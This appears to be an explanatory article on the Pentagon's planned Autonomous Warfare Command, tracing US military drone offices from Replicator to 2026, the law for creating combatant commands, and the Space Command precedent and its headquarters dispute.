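# The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command

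## What was announced, and how the US military is organised

The US Department of Defense, usually called the Pentagon after its building, plans to open a headquarters called the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, by 1 October 2027. The command would bring the American military's scattered work on drones, robots and other autonomous weapons under one four-star general or admiral, the highest rank US officers now hold. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026.

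AutoWarCom would be a combatant command, a joint headquarters that directs forces from several military services. The United States has eleven of these and seldom adds one. The last was Space Command, in 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counted AutoWarCom as the twelfth. A team is still planning the command, which has no permanent commander, and Congress has not passed the legislation the Pentagon wants for it.

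(Official papers often say "Department of War", a secondary title that President Trump approved by executive order in 2025, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inside the Room for Trump and Hegseth’s Speeches to Top Military Brass* explains.)

### The speech at Quantico

Hegseth made the announcement in what he called his "State of the Force" address to hundreds of junior officers and enlisted leaders at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He had also given such a speech the year before. Earlier defence secretaries mostly spoke to troops in small or private settings, according to the Associated Press article *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026).

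The United States had by then been at war with Iran for seven months. Cheap Iranian drones had killed American troops, and US forces in the region had used up hundreds of expensive interceptor missiles against Iran's drones and missiles. Pentagon planners discuss this problem in terms of the "cost exchange", which compares what one side spends to destroy or stop something with what the other side spent on it. By this measure, a defender loses when it shoots down a drone worth tens of thousands of dollars with a missile worth a few million.

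Hegseth told his audience that war was changing faster than the process meant to support it. He blamed cheap computing, commercial manufacturing and "superintelligence" for putting precise, low-cost strikes in many more hands. (That last word is President Trump's new term for AI in general. Hegseth was not talking about a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone.)

His main example was Ukraine, from which he concluded that a military needs a system built to adapt. He did not claim that any one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). On the Ukrainian front, a drone design can stop working within weeks once the other side learns to jam its radio link, so an army that bought a million of the best drones available last year may find them ineffective now.

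Hegseth wants to combine military purchasing with warfighting, an approach he called "warfighting acquisition". Soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would work on the same problem in short cycles, and decisions and money would move out of the Pentagon towards front-line units. He also promised new military occupational specialties (the services' job categories) so that a soldier or sailor who is good with drones can make a career of it. The command's task would be to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force" (all the services together), as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

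The announcement included no promise to give up older weapons. Weeks (2026), writing for the anti-war site Antiwar.com in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, took the speech to imply that the Pentagon would keep fielding very expensive platforms while also exploring the new systems.

Hegseth also announced a 20% cut in the number of generals and admirals, new cadet programmes at five universities, an Office of Religious Affairs, and a study of future warfare called Project Meridian. He also announced a plan called FORTRESS America, to give bases their own power and better protection, and a contest among the states to host a new base. In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Cancian (2026) judged that all the initiatives face a long process, whether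 or not they have bipartisan support.

### What exists in December 2026

News reports differed on what Hegseth had announced at Quantico. Vincent's headline said the United States was creating a command, and Reuters wrote that Hegseth had announced its creation. Associated Press wrote, accurately, that he had announced "the intention to create" one. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news item based on the department's release, says AutoWarCom is to be a four-star functional combatant command by 1 October 2027.

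On the day of the announcement, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, the team that is to prepare the command over the following year. The latest news from the team is a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Under the memo, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Hegseth had said in September that a four-star commander would "soon" raise the flag, but two months later the Pentagon had still not chosen that officer.

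Under the memo, AutoWarCom is to reach "initial operational capability" by October 2027, meaning that it can do a minimum version of its job. A headquarters can meet that standard with only part of its staff in place and much of its work still done by other offices. Even if the schedule holds, the command would just be starting out in October 2027 and would not yet be the finished organisation that Hegseth described.

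AutoWarCom also now has an approved mission. According to the memo, it is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the joint force and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", keep adapting them, deliver lasting combat power and win the cost exchange. In the American system, combatant commands mostly do not build or sustain capabilities.

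### Who raises forces and who uses them

The American military's six services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands use the resulting forces. Orders to fight go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the combatant commander. The heads of the Army and the Navy are not in that chain of command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is also outside it. The chairman advises the president and can pass on orders but commands no combat forces.

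The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 gave this arrangement its modern form. Congress had formally removed the services from the chain of command in 1958, but they kept strong control over their own units, and commanders in the field often lacked the authority to make those units work together. Problems in two operations built support for reform. In 1980, crews and troops from several services tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without having rehearsed the whole plan together, and the mission failed in the desert. In the 1983 invasion of Grenada, some Army units could not reach Navy ships by radio. Goldwater-Nichols gave each combatant commander clear authority over every unit assigned to the command, regardless of service.

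Seven of the eleven existing commands are regional. The other four are functional, which means that each is defined by a task and can work anywhere. Space Command counts as regional because the Pentagon assigns it an area, which begins about 100 kilometres up.

| Command | Kind | Area or task |
|---|---|---|
| Africa Command | Regional | Africa, except Egypt |
| Central Command | Regional | The Middle East, Egypt and Central Asia |
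| European Command | Regional | Europe, including Russia and Turkey |
| Indo-Pacific Command | Regional | Asia from India eastwards, Australia and the Pacific |
| Northern Command | Regional | North America, including defence of the United States |
| Southern Command | Regional | Central and South America and the Caribbean |
| Space Command | Regional | Space |
| Cyber Command | Functional | Operations on computer networks |
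| Special Operations Command | Functional | Commandos and other special forces |
| Strategic Command | Functional | Nuclear weapons and deterrence |
| Transportation Command | Functional | Moving troops and supplies |

AutoWarCom would join the functional group.

The example of a small reconnaissance drone shows why Hegseth thinks the present system is too slow for drones. The Army decides that it needs such a drone, asks for the money, buys it and trains the soldier who will fly it. The soldier's unit then deploys to the Middle East, where Central Command decides what the unit does. If the enemy starts to jam the drone's radio, the people who see the problem first work for Central Command, but the budget that would pay for a new radio belongs to the Army. Central Command has to ask the Army for the radio, although there are faster procedures for urgent requests.

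This split does little harm for a tank or a destroyer, which changes slowly and serves for decades. It even helps, because someone has to plan the force of 2040 while the commanders deal with this week. It causes more trouble for a drone that needs a new radio every few weeks. Hegseth's answer is to give AutoWarCom "service-like authorities", meaning powers over such things as budgets, purchasing and training that normally belong to a service. Special Operations Command already holds some of these powers, as does Cyber Command to a lesser degree. AutoWarCom would therefore combine some of the roles of a service and a command, and many of the disputes about the plan stem from that overlap.

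A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters inside a combatant command, with a narrower mission. US Forces Korea, which belongs to Indo-Pacific Command, is one. The two levels differ mainly in their access to the defence secretary. A combatant commander answers directly to the secretary, while the head of a sub-unified command answers to a combatant commander. The Pentagon first planned a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, and in April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that it was coming soon, DefenseScoop reported. Five months later he was asking for a full combatant command.

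A component command is the part of a combatant command that one service supplies and runs. The Pacific Fleet, the Navy's component in Indo-Pacific Command, gets its ships, crews and money from the Navy and its operational orders from the joint commander. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that Hegseth has said each service will set up a component for AutoWarCom too. If the usual pattern holds, the people who fly the drones would still belong to the Army or Navy and build their careers there. The services would then keep a good deal of influence over a command meant partly to bypass their usual ways of working.

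### Drones, and how much they decide for themselves

A drone is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with no crew aboard. Official papers call all of these "unmanned systems". The best-known American military drone is the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller aircraft with a wingspan similar to a small airliner's. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station, often on another continent, and a person decides when it fires, so it is not autonomous in any strong sense.

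A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits its target. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in very large numbers, carries a warhead in its nose and can fly well over a thousand kilometres. In its basic form, it flies itself the whole way to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so a person has chosen what it will hit.

"Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for equipment cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. Such equipment can still be reusable. The XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force and the Marine Corps have tested, can land and fly again. But it costs only a few million dollars, so a commander might send it somewhere he would not send a crewed fighter, which costs many tens of millions and has a pilot in it. Planners call the wider idea of fighting with large numbers of attritable systems "affordable attrition".

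An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This is close to the wording of the Pentagon's directive on the subject, and it covers weapons much older than the current excitement about AI, such as Israel's Harpy, which dates from the last century. Its operator launches it towards an area that may contain enemy air defences. It circles, searches for radar signals, and dives on a radar it finds. The operator chooses the area and the kind of target but does not select the particular radar.

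The differences are easiest to see in a single machine. Take a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, hunting a tank:

- The pilot watches a video feed and steers it all the way into the tank. The drone is remotely piloted, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the attack fails.
- The pilot finds the tank on the video and marks it, and software flies the last kilometre, with or without a radio link. The drone is partly autonomous, because a person still chose the target.
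- The pilot sends the drone to a stretch of road and loses contact, and software finds a tank there and attacks it. Now the drone is an autonomous weapon.

These could be the same quadcopter from the outside, with the same motors, camera and charge. The second case might differ from the third only by a software update, so it is hard to tell kinds of drone apart by looking at them or reading a purchase order.

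*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, recommends against calling whole systems autonomous. It advises stating which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. By that standard, the Shahed is autonomous only in navigation, of the functions relevant here, while the Harpy is autonomous in choosing targets, but only targets of a single type.

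By contrast, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include software that commands weapons and directs forces. Under that definition, a program that picks targets and assigns them to missiles would count, even if each missile is quite simple. This is a proposal, not official policy, but it covers a case that the quadcopter example misses, since there the same machine makes the decision and carries the explosive.

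AutoWarCom's remit covers all three of the quadcopter's modes, despite the command's name. Hegseth spoke of "autonomous and robotic" capabilities, and the November memo describes the mission in terms of "unmanned capabilities", a phrase that applies equally to a drone flown by a human pilot and to a Harpy.

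## The drone offices that came before, from Replicator to 2026

The Pentagon has been trying since 2023 to get cheap drones to its forces in large numbers. AutoWarCom would absorb, replace or work alongside the offices created for that purpose.

### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the first of these efforts, Replicator, in August 2023. She promised to field attritable autonomous systems in "multiple thousands", in several domains of warfare, within 18 to 24 months. Campbell and McCubrey (2024), in *The Department of Defense’s Roadmap to Mass Autonomy*, called the goal audacious. Hicks was thinking of China, whose factories can produce weapons faster than American ones. General David Berger, who led the Marine Corps until 2023, had reached a similar view some years earlier. He told a Washington audience that if the United States could not outbuild China,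 robots were at least "a way to make yourself bigger than you are".

Berger was speaking in August 2025, the month of Replicator's deadline, on a panel with two of the programme's former managers. The transcript, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), is the fullest inside account of how the programme worked. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, ran it day to day but had little power over anyone else. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, said Hicks had blamed the Pentagon's slowness on its culture more than on its legal powers or budgets. So Hicks left every organisation with its usual job and pressed them all to work faster and together. The services bought the drones, the combatant commands worked out how to use them, and the Pentagon's research office planned the tests. The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group,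 a committee that Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) lists among the programme's main bodies, brought the senior leaders together.

Replicator also started without a budget of its own. Hicks's team asked Congress for permission to move money, much of it from the services, that other programmes were not going to spend in time. Spending came to roughly half a billion dollars a year.

Some of this went on designs that were already in production and only needed a bigger order, such as the Switchblade, a small drone that circles until its operator sends it into a target. The team also backed newer companies, knowing that some would not be able to produce in large numbers by the deadline. The Army got Switchblades and two models of reconnaissance drone, the Marine Corps got a longer-range attack drone called the Altius-600, and the Navy got help buying uncrewed boats.

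The managers came to think that they had started with the wrong problem. Kumar admitted that in August 2023 she had mostly asked how to deliver more drones. But thousands of drones are of limited use to a commander who can't direct them together effectively, and the software for that turned out to be the hard part. The Pentagon had plenty of data for building it, but the data was scattered across so many places that the team spent about six months collecting it. Kumar said that even in 2025, operating drones together became much more complex beyond about thirty.

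T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed the drone-buying side of Replicator, left a couple of months before the deadline. By then, he said, the programme had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract, which he counted as "mission accomplished". This fell short of what Hicks had promised, because the drones on contract were not yet in the field. The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret.

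Some units put those few hundred to good use. Allen told of a brigade commander whose formation had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator supplied him with Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, and in exercises they were among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing everything that still needed fixing. Allen thought that for fighting on land, the military probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered.

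People who followed the programme blame different things for the shortfall. Current and former officials told The Washington Times about turf wars inside the Pentagon, and some established arms companies thought DIU favoured Silicon Valley start-ups. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), Replicator suffered from having no permanent home and no steady funding. This weakness came from Hicks's design, under which none of the services owned the programme. She could push them to cooperate while she was in office, but she left with the Biden administration in January 2025. Kumar raised a similar problem when she asked which part of the Pentagon would maintain the shared software over the long term.

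In June 2026, a Senate staffer gave the diagnosis closest to the case for AutoWarCom. "The real issue from the Replicator days", the staffer said, was that the Pentagon was buying drones without a coherent way to "force generate" them (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). Generating a force means turning equipment into a unit that a commander can use, with trained operators, spare parts, tactics and someone in charge. Allen's brigade had all of these because it was already an Army brigade, while a new stock of drones comes with none of them.

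Replicator's second part, Replicator 2, was for defence against small drones. On 28 August 2025 Hegseth told the Army secretary to set up a separate body for that job, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the department's news service reported (Olay, 2025, *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force*). According to Small Wars Journal, the task force answers to the deputy defence secretary, can buy equipment itself, and took over Replicator 2's resources.

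### DAWG

In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times that the whole Replicator portfolio had moved from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, inside Special Operations Command. DAWG's first director was Lieutenant General Francis Donovan, a Marine who had been second-in-command of Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal had reported that DAWG had less than two years to deliver, according to a summary by the radio station WJBC.

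(Some accounts say that the Pentagon "dissolved" Replicator, while Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, insisted in December 2025 that it was "alive". Both are fair descriptions. The name and the office went, and the work carried on under new management.)

Special Operations Command was a sensible place for the group because it has its own equipment budget and is used to buying small quantities quickly. But two former defence officials warned The Washington Times that DAWG might run into problems the DIU team had already worked through. One of them hoped DAWG would remember that the big traditional contractors often cannot increase production quickly, while venture-backed companies can.

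The Pentagon drew a different lesson from Replicator, which it called one of many cases in which the department "would go around the existing system". It said Hegseth meant to change that system so that nobody would have to go around it. For the time being, though, the Pentagon was still bypassing the services' ordinary purchasing offices through DAWG, a special group outside them.

DAWG concentrated on larger drones with longer ranges. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was working with Paparo on one-way attack drones of this kind, while Drone Dominance, Hegseth's separate buying programme, handled the small ones. Paparo needed range because drones in the Pacific might have to cross hundreds of kilometres of sea. He said his forces were testing the idea in simulations and in live exercises held in secure places away from the western Pacific, according to Breaking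 Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025).

By March 2026 DAWG had a new director, Army Major General Steven Marks. His written statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 5 March, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (Marks, 2026), described DAWG's mission as matching what commanders need with what engineers can invent and factories can build. He wrote that operators and engineers worked side by side, so that a fault found in a test went straight to the people who could fix it.

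Marks's main example was Rubicon, a generously funded Russian drone unit that operates outside the army's normal doctrine. It buys its equipment centrally, develops its own tactics and trains its own operators. Relying on public reporting from Ukraine, Marks said Russian drones were hunting artillery and supply hubs behind the front with devastating effect. He concluded that the advantage comes from how a military organises its drones as well as from owning them. This is a better argument for a command than for DAWG, which had no standing force of drone units to send into battle.

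Marks wrote of his group, DAWG, "This model works", and credited it with faster development, more participation by industry and less duplication among the services. He gave no figure for drones delivered and said only that DAWG was "positioned to deliver". Without a figure, his claim of success has little support, though DAWG may have produced drones in secret programmes that a public statement would leave out. Less than four months later, Hegseth wrote that the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale".

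DAWG's role also stayed narrower than one might expect from its proposed budget. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $54.6 billion for the group, up from $225.9 million the year before. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that looks for good technology and tests it with the companies, and said the military services would help carry out many of the programmes.

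### Southern Command's own Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 a second body appeared, the Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command (SAWC), with almost the same name as the later AutoWarCom. Donovan ordered its creation after leaving DAWG to become the four-star commander of Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. His headquarters announced it on 21 April, according to SOFX, a news site about special forces.

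SAWC belongs to one regional command and would work only in that region, while AutoWarCom would not be tied to a region. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) lists SAWC's main tasks as disrupting drug cartels and helping after large natural disasters, in both cases with allied governments. Donovan called the region ideal for trying out new systems because its terrain and conditions vary so much. He also had willing partners there.

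SAWC was closely tied to DAWG, which was to help it find the people and equipment it needed. Donovan's announcement repeated a phrase from Marks's Senate statement a month earlier, that autonomous warfare runs "from the seafloor to space and across the cyber domain". In late April SAWC was still just starting. The announcement described what it would do "once fully established" but gave no date.

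The similar names caused confusion within days. On 29 April Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee, "We will shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare". He might have meant SAWC, which could become a sub-unified command inside Southern Command, or a new headquarters somewhere else. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that when its reporter asked which he meant, a Pentagon official referred him back to the testimony.

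It is unclear whether the Pentagon formally set up the sub-unified command. DIU's web page *Autonomous Warfare* refers to Hegseth's "recent creation" of one, but that may just be a loose description of his April promise. Hegseth had not told the committee which combatant command it would belong to.

### The unmanned systems portfolio manager

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth turned to purchasing and signed a memo that created a single manager for most of the Pentagon's drone programmes. The Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, or DRPM UxS, answers to the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, without the usual layers in between. The Pentagon had first used this arrangement in July 2025 for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence of the United States, and had since extended it to submarines and a group of major Air Force programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth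 creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026).

The memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), divides the programmes as follows:

| Kind of system | Under the manager | Outside, or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Groups 1 to 3, the Pentagon's smaller drones, up to about 600 kg | Larger drones, such as the Reaper and the Air Force's planned robot wingmen |
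| Boats and ships | Nearly all uncrewed surface vessels | The Navy's current medium-sized vessel |
| Submarines | Uncrewed underwater vessels | Shared with the submarine portfolio manager |
| Ground vehicles | Uncrewed ground systems | |
| Software | Autonomy, AI and swarming | |
| Defence against drones | Systems for every domain | |

The portfolio also excludes programmes that already count as "major" under purchasing law, whatever their type. The manager does get the logistics for the portfolio's drones and the online marketplaces where units can order them. An attack drone the size of a Shahed falls within the limit for aircraft, so the portfolio includes most of the cheap weapons that Hegseth cares about.

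Unlike Hicks, who had to persuade the services, this manager can give them orders. Only the defence secretary and his deputy rank higher on drone purchases. The manager decides when a programme may move to its next stage and when a drone is ready for mass production, and, where the law allows, can stop a system from reaching the troops. The manager also sets common technical standards so that one service's drone can work with another's software. Within the law, the services must buy drones as the manager directs and change the drone budgets they submit if the manager orders it. If a service secretary objects, Feinberg settles the dispute.

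The manager can direct other organisations' people and work, but Hegseth wrote that this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". In the earlier example of the jammed reconnaissance drone, the manager could find the money for a new radio and have the Army buy it ahead of other orders. Central Command would still decide where the drone flies, and the Army would still supply the soldier. This limit is probably the best clue to why Hegseth wanted a command as well.

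The memo also put DAWG and Joint Interagency Task Force 401 under the manager, although their staff stayed where they were. It does not mention SAWC. The Navy followed on 5 August with its own portfolio manager, which is to work with the Pentagon's, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

Hegseth named nobody to run the new office when he signed the memo. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss* reports that a spokesperson would not say whether it had an interim director. Most of the memo's deadlines run from the day the director is appointed. Within 90 days of appointment, the director was to identify every existing programme that belonged in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule and staff, so the Pentagon was evidently reorganising its drone programmes before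 it had a full list of them.

### From a sub-unified command to a full one

The best-documented step between Hegseth's promise in April and his announcement in September came on 11 June, when the Senate Armed Services Committee published a summary of its annual defence bill. The bill would permit a four-star "Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command" with special powers over testing and limited powers to buy drones from the marketplaces. A committee staffer said that Ukraine's separate drone service had partly inspired the idea, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

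The senators left the decision to the Pentagon. Tim Kaine, a Democrat who supported this provision but voted against the bill, described the text as "permissive, not mandatory". The senators also seem to have seen a separate command as a temporary need. The staffer expected the job of raising drone forces to return to the services "sometime in the future".

Hegseth's plan came three and a half months after the Senate's and resembles it in rank and in much of its purpose, so some influence is likely. But the idea need not have started in the Senate. The same staffer told reporters that the Pentagon had long debated whether drones needed a central organisation in their early years. *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, claims that the Pentagon wanted a full command from the start, citing "internal documents" that show an intention to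 turn DAWG into a unified combatant command. If so, the sub-unified command that Hegseth promised in April may have been only a first stage. But the article is weak evidence of the Pentagon's private plans, because it does not identify the documents and gets Replicator's goal badly wrong, putting it at hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028.

In October Colonel Michael Penn told an Army conference in Washington that DAWG had recently become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, which reports to the portfolio manager. DAWG therefore did not become the new command, at least not directly. Penn was in a position to know because he leads Task Force Easy, a team for small attack drones and ground robots that had worked under DAWG. But the only source for the change is his remark, which Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*.

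The new name is a little odd, because a joint task force is normally a temporary headquarters that commands forces for a particular mission, and this one reports to an office that may not direct forces in operations. The task force may be a stopgap until AutoWarCom can take it over.

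## How a combatant command is created, and what happened with Space Command

President Trump can create AutoWarCom without a vote in Congress. Under Section 161 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, the president establishes combatant commands through the defence secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The president also sets each command's "force structure", roughly what sorts of units it has and how many.

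The president must notify and brief Congress within 60 days after establishing a new command. (Until 2022, only notice was required.) This duty does not apply "during time of hostilities or imminent threat of hostilities", so Trump might not have to notify Congress formally if he established AutoWarCom while the United States was still fighting Iran. The exemption would make little practical difference, since Hegseth has already announced the plan publicly.

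Under section 161, a "unified" combatant command has "broad, continuing missions" and forces from at least two of the three military departments. The Department of the Navy includes the Marine Corps, and the Department of the Air Force includes the Space Force. AutoWarCom would qualify if every service supplied a component.

The president sets out his decisions in the Unified Command Plan, which gives each command its missions and, for regional commands, its area of the world. Few Americans have heard of the plan, according to CSIS's *Form Follows Function*, but changes to it created Central Command in 1983 and Africa Command in 2007. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs must review the commands at least every two years and recommend any changes. A president can also order a new command before the plan is updated. Trump did this with Space Command in 2018, leaving the full list of its powers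 for the next update.

A combatant commander can set up a sub-unified command with only the defence secretary's approval, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*. When Hegseth switched from a sub-unified command to a full one, the final decision therefore moved from him to the president, but not to Congress.

### Where Congress does have a say

Antiwar.com's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* said that the Pentagon would need congressional approval to launch AutoWarCom. That is wrong about the headquarters itself but closer to the truth about the command Hegseth described, which would need powers and money that only Congress can give.

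Any new combatant commander gets a standard set of powers under section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. He can organise the units assigned to him and direct their operations, joint training and logistics. He also has some control over their equipment, as far as his missions require. But he has to wait for the defence secretary to tell the services which units to assign to him, and the standard powers do not include running his own weapons programmes. Congress gave Special Operations Command and Cyber Command extra powers in separate sections of the law. Space Command has no section of its own and exists under the president's general authority to create commands.

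Joint Forces Command, a Virginia headquarters that ran experiments in how the services could fight together, shows how separate these decisions are. In 2003 Congress added a section to title 10 on buying powers for the command with that job. In January 2011 President Obama approved the closure of Joint Forces Command in a short memo, citing section 161 and his authority as commander in chief, and had the defence secretary notify Congress. The section on buying powers stayed in the law until 2018, years after the command closed.

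A later president could close AutoWarCom in the same way unless Congress required the command to exist, as it did for Special Operations Command. The Senate's 2026 bill would only permit the command.

Congress also controls the money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds for AutoWarCom are to come from a budget bill that may not pass. Without those funds, Trump could still sign the order, and the Pentagon could probably lend the new headquarters some officers and offices, but it would struggle to hire a permanent civilian staff.

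Lawmakers had already used this lever on a different reorganisation. In December 2025 they were demanding a detailed assessment of costs and risks before releasing money for a leaked plan to merge the eleven combatant commands into eight, Small Wars Journal reported. (The Pentagon would not comment on the leak. Less than a year later it was planning a twelfth command.)

The Senate can also block the president's choice of commander, because it must confirm four-star officers. Section 164 limits that choice to officers who have the military's formal qualification in joint work and have served a full joint tour as a general or admiral. The president can waive these conditions in the national interest, and might want to if the officers who know most about drones are too junior to have done such a tour.

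### From one Space Command to another

The United States has had two Space Commands. The first opened in 1985 at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs and was responsible for the military's space systems, including those for communications, navigation and weather. It closed on 1 October 2002, when the Pentagon merged it into Strategic Command in Nebraska, according to a 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, *Evaluation of DoD Roles and Processes Leading up to the July 2023*.

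Congress returned to the subject in August 2018 with a smaller plan. That year's defence act added a section to title 10 for a sub-unified command for space inside Strategic Command. On 18 December 2018, Trump instead ordered a full combatant command in a memo of about 200 words. Congress accepted his decision and repealed its own section in December 2019. AutoWarCom has followed a similar path so far.

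Trump's memo gave Space Command the general responsibilities of any combatant command and the space duties of Strategic Command. It also made the new command responsible for the joint training of space forces and providing them to other commanders. The defence secretary was to recommend a commander and a deputy for the Senate to confirm. The command opened on 29 August 2019. The memo called it a "functional" command, but it now counts as a regional one.

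Many people confuse Space Command with the Space Force, which Congress did not create until that December, in the same act that removed the section on the sub-unified command. The Space Force is a service that trains satellite operators and buys most of the satellites. Space Command directs those operators in military operations, along with space units from the other services.

Even local papers that have covered the story for years get this wrong. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado sues Trump over retaliatory space command relocation* describes Space Command as formerly part of the Air Force, although Trump took its duties from Strategic Command. The location of Space Command's headquarters adds to the confusion, because Peterson Space Force Base was formerly Peterson Air Force Base.

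Trump needed only his own signature to create Space Command, but he needed an act of Congress to create the Space Force. The Senate Armed Services Committee considered both a command and a new service for drones, and chose a command after what one official called a "very spirited" debate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

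### What "fully operational" meant

General James Dickinson, then head of Space Command, declared initial operational capability in August 2021 and full operational capability on 15 December 2023. Full capability came nearly two years earlier than first projected, according to *U.S. Space Command* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

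Full operational capability is supposed to mean that a command has all the people, equipment and training it needs for its missions. But in October 2024, ten months after the declaration, Space Command had filled only 1,024 of its 1,379 authorised posts, or about 74%. It had 576 of the 809 civilians it was meant to have. Officials told GAO that civilians were reluctant to join without knowing where the headquarters would be, and that hiring them takes longer than assigning military staff.

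About 380 contractors helped fill the gap. They added to the cost and took what they had learned with them when they left. Officials also said contractors could not do some of the most sensitive work.

Space Command worked in four buildings around Colorado Springs, two of them leased. GAO's auditors saw whole floors where at least two people shared each cubicle in staggered shifts. A trailer beside the main building, left over from an earlier deployment, provided extra space for secret work. The command also depended on an Air Force computer network that had delays and unexpected outages.

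Dickinson's declaration may still have been true, since Space Command could carry out its missions and GAO accepted that it was fully operational. But the command held that status with a quarter of its posts empty and with arrangements that its own officials called unsustainable. Initial capability is a much lower standard, so if AutoWarCom meets its deadline for it, the public will learn little from the announcement until the Pentagon also publishes how many people and units the command has.

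In July 2023 Space Command proposed a permanent headquarters in Colorado Springs that would cost about $1.5 billion to build, not including furniture, equipment and computer systems. Construction would have run from January 2029 to January 2034. By March 2025 planning had stopped, largely because Congress had frozen spending on the building for part of 2024 while auditors reviewed the choice of Colorado, and House members had then proposed a longer freeze.

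### The fight over the headquarters

The Air Force began looking for a permanent site in December 2018, the month of Trump's memo. Its first list had six bases, four of them in Colorado. In March 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper told the Air Force to start again with a more open contest, so it wrote to the governors of all 50 states and got 66 nominations. It scored 50 of them on 21 criteria, including the supply of qualified workers and parking.

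On 13 January 2021, a week before the end of Trump's first term, the Air Force named Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, as its preferred site for Space Command's headquarters. Senior officials had met at the White House two days earlier. Former officials later gave GAO different accounts of who had made the choice.

The inspector general's office judged in May 2022 that the process used in the contest had been reasonable. GAO, which compared the process with 21 of its standards for weighing alternatives, was more critical. It found that the Air Force had fully or substantially met seven, partly met seven, and barely or not at all met the rest.

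The Air Force spent another year on reviews, and Huntsville kept coming out ahead. A contractor's study estimated that moving there would cost $426 million less over 15 years than staying in Colorado Springs. The study also found that Space Command would reach full capability soonest if it stayed.

GAO found weaknesses in this work too. The Air Force had sized the building for 1,450 people, although the command expected 1,800. The Air Force's cost estimate also left out measures to keep the command running during a move, such as hiring replacements for staff who would not leave Colorado. Space Command expected some of these measures to cost much more than the Air Force did. The real saving was therefore probably smaller than $426 million, although nobody has published a better figure.

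Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, had the authority to choose the base but never announced a decision. He told GAO that he held off in autumn 2022 because he did not want to announce any base just before the midterm elections. In April 2023, Dickinson told him that Space Command would be fully operational by August in the buildings it already had. The Air Force had thought this impossible without a new headquarters, and Kendall ordered another round of analysis.

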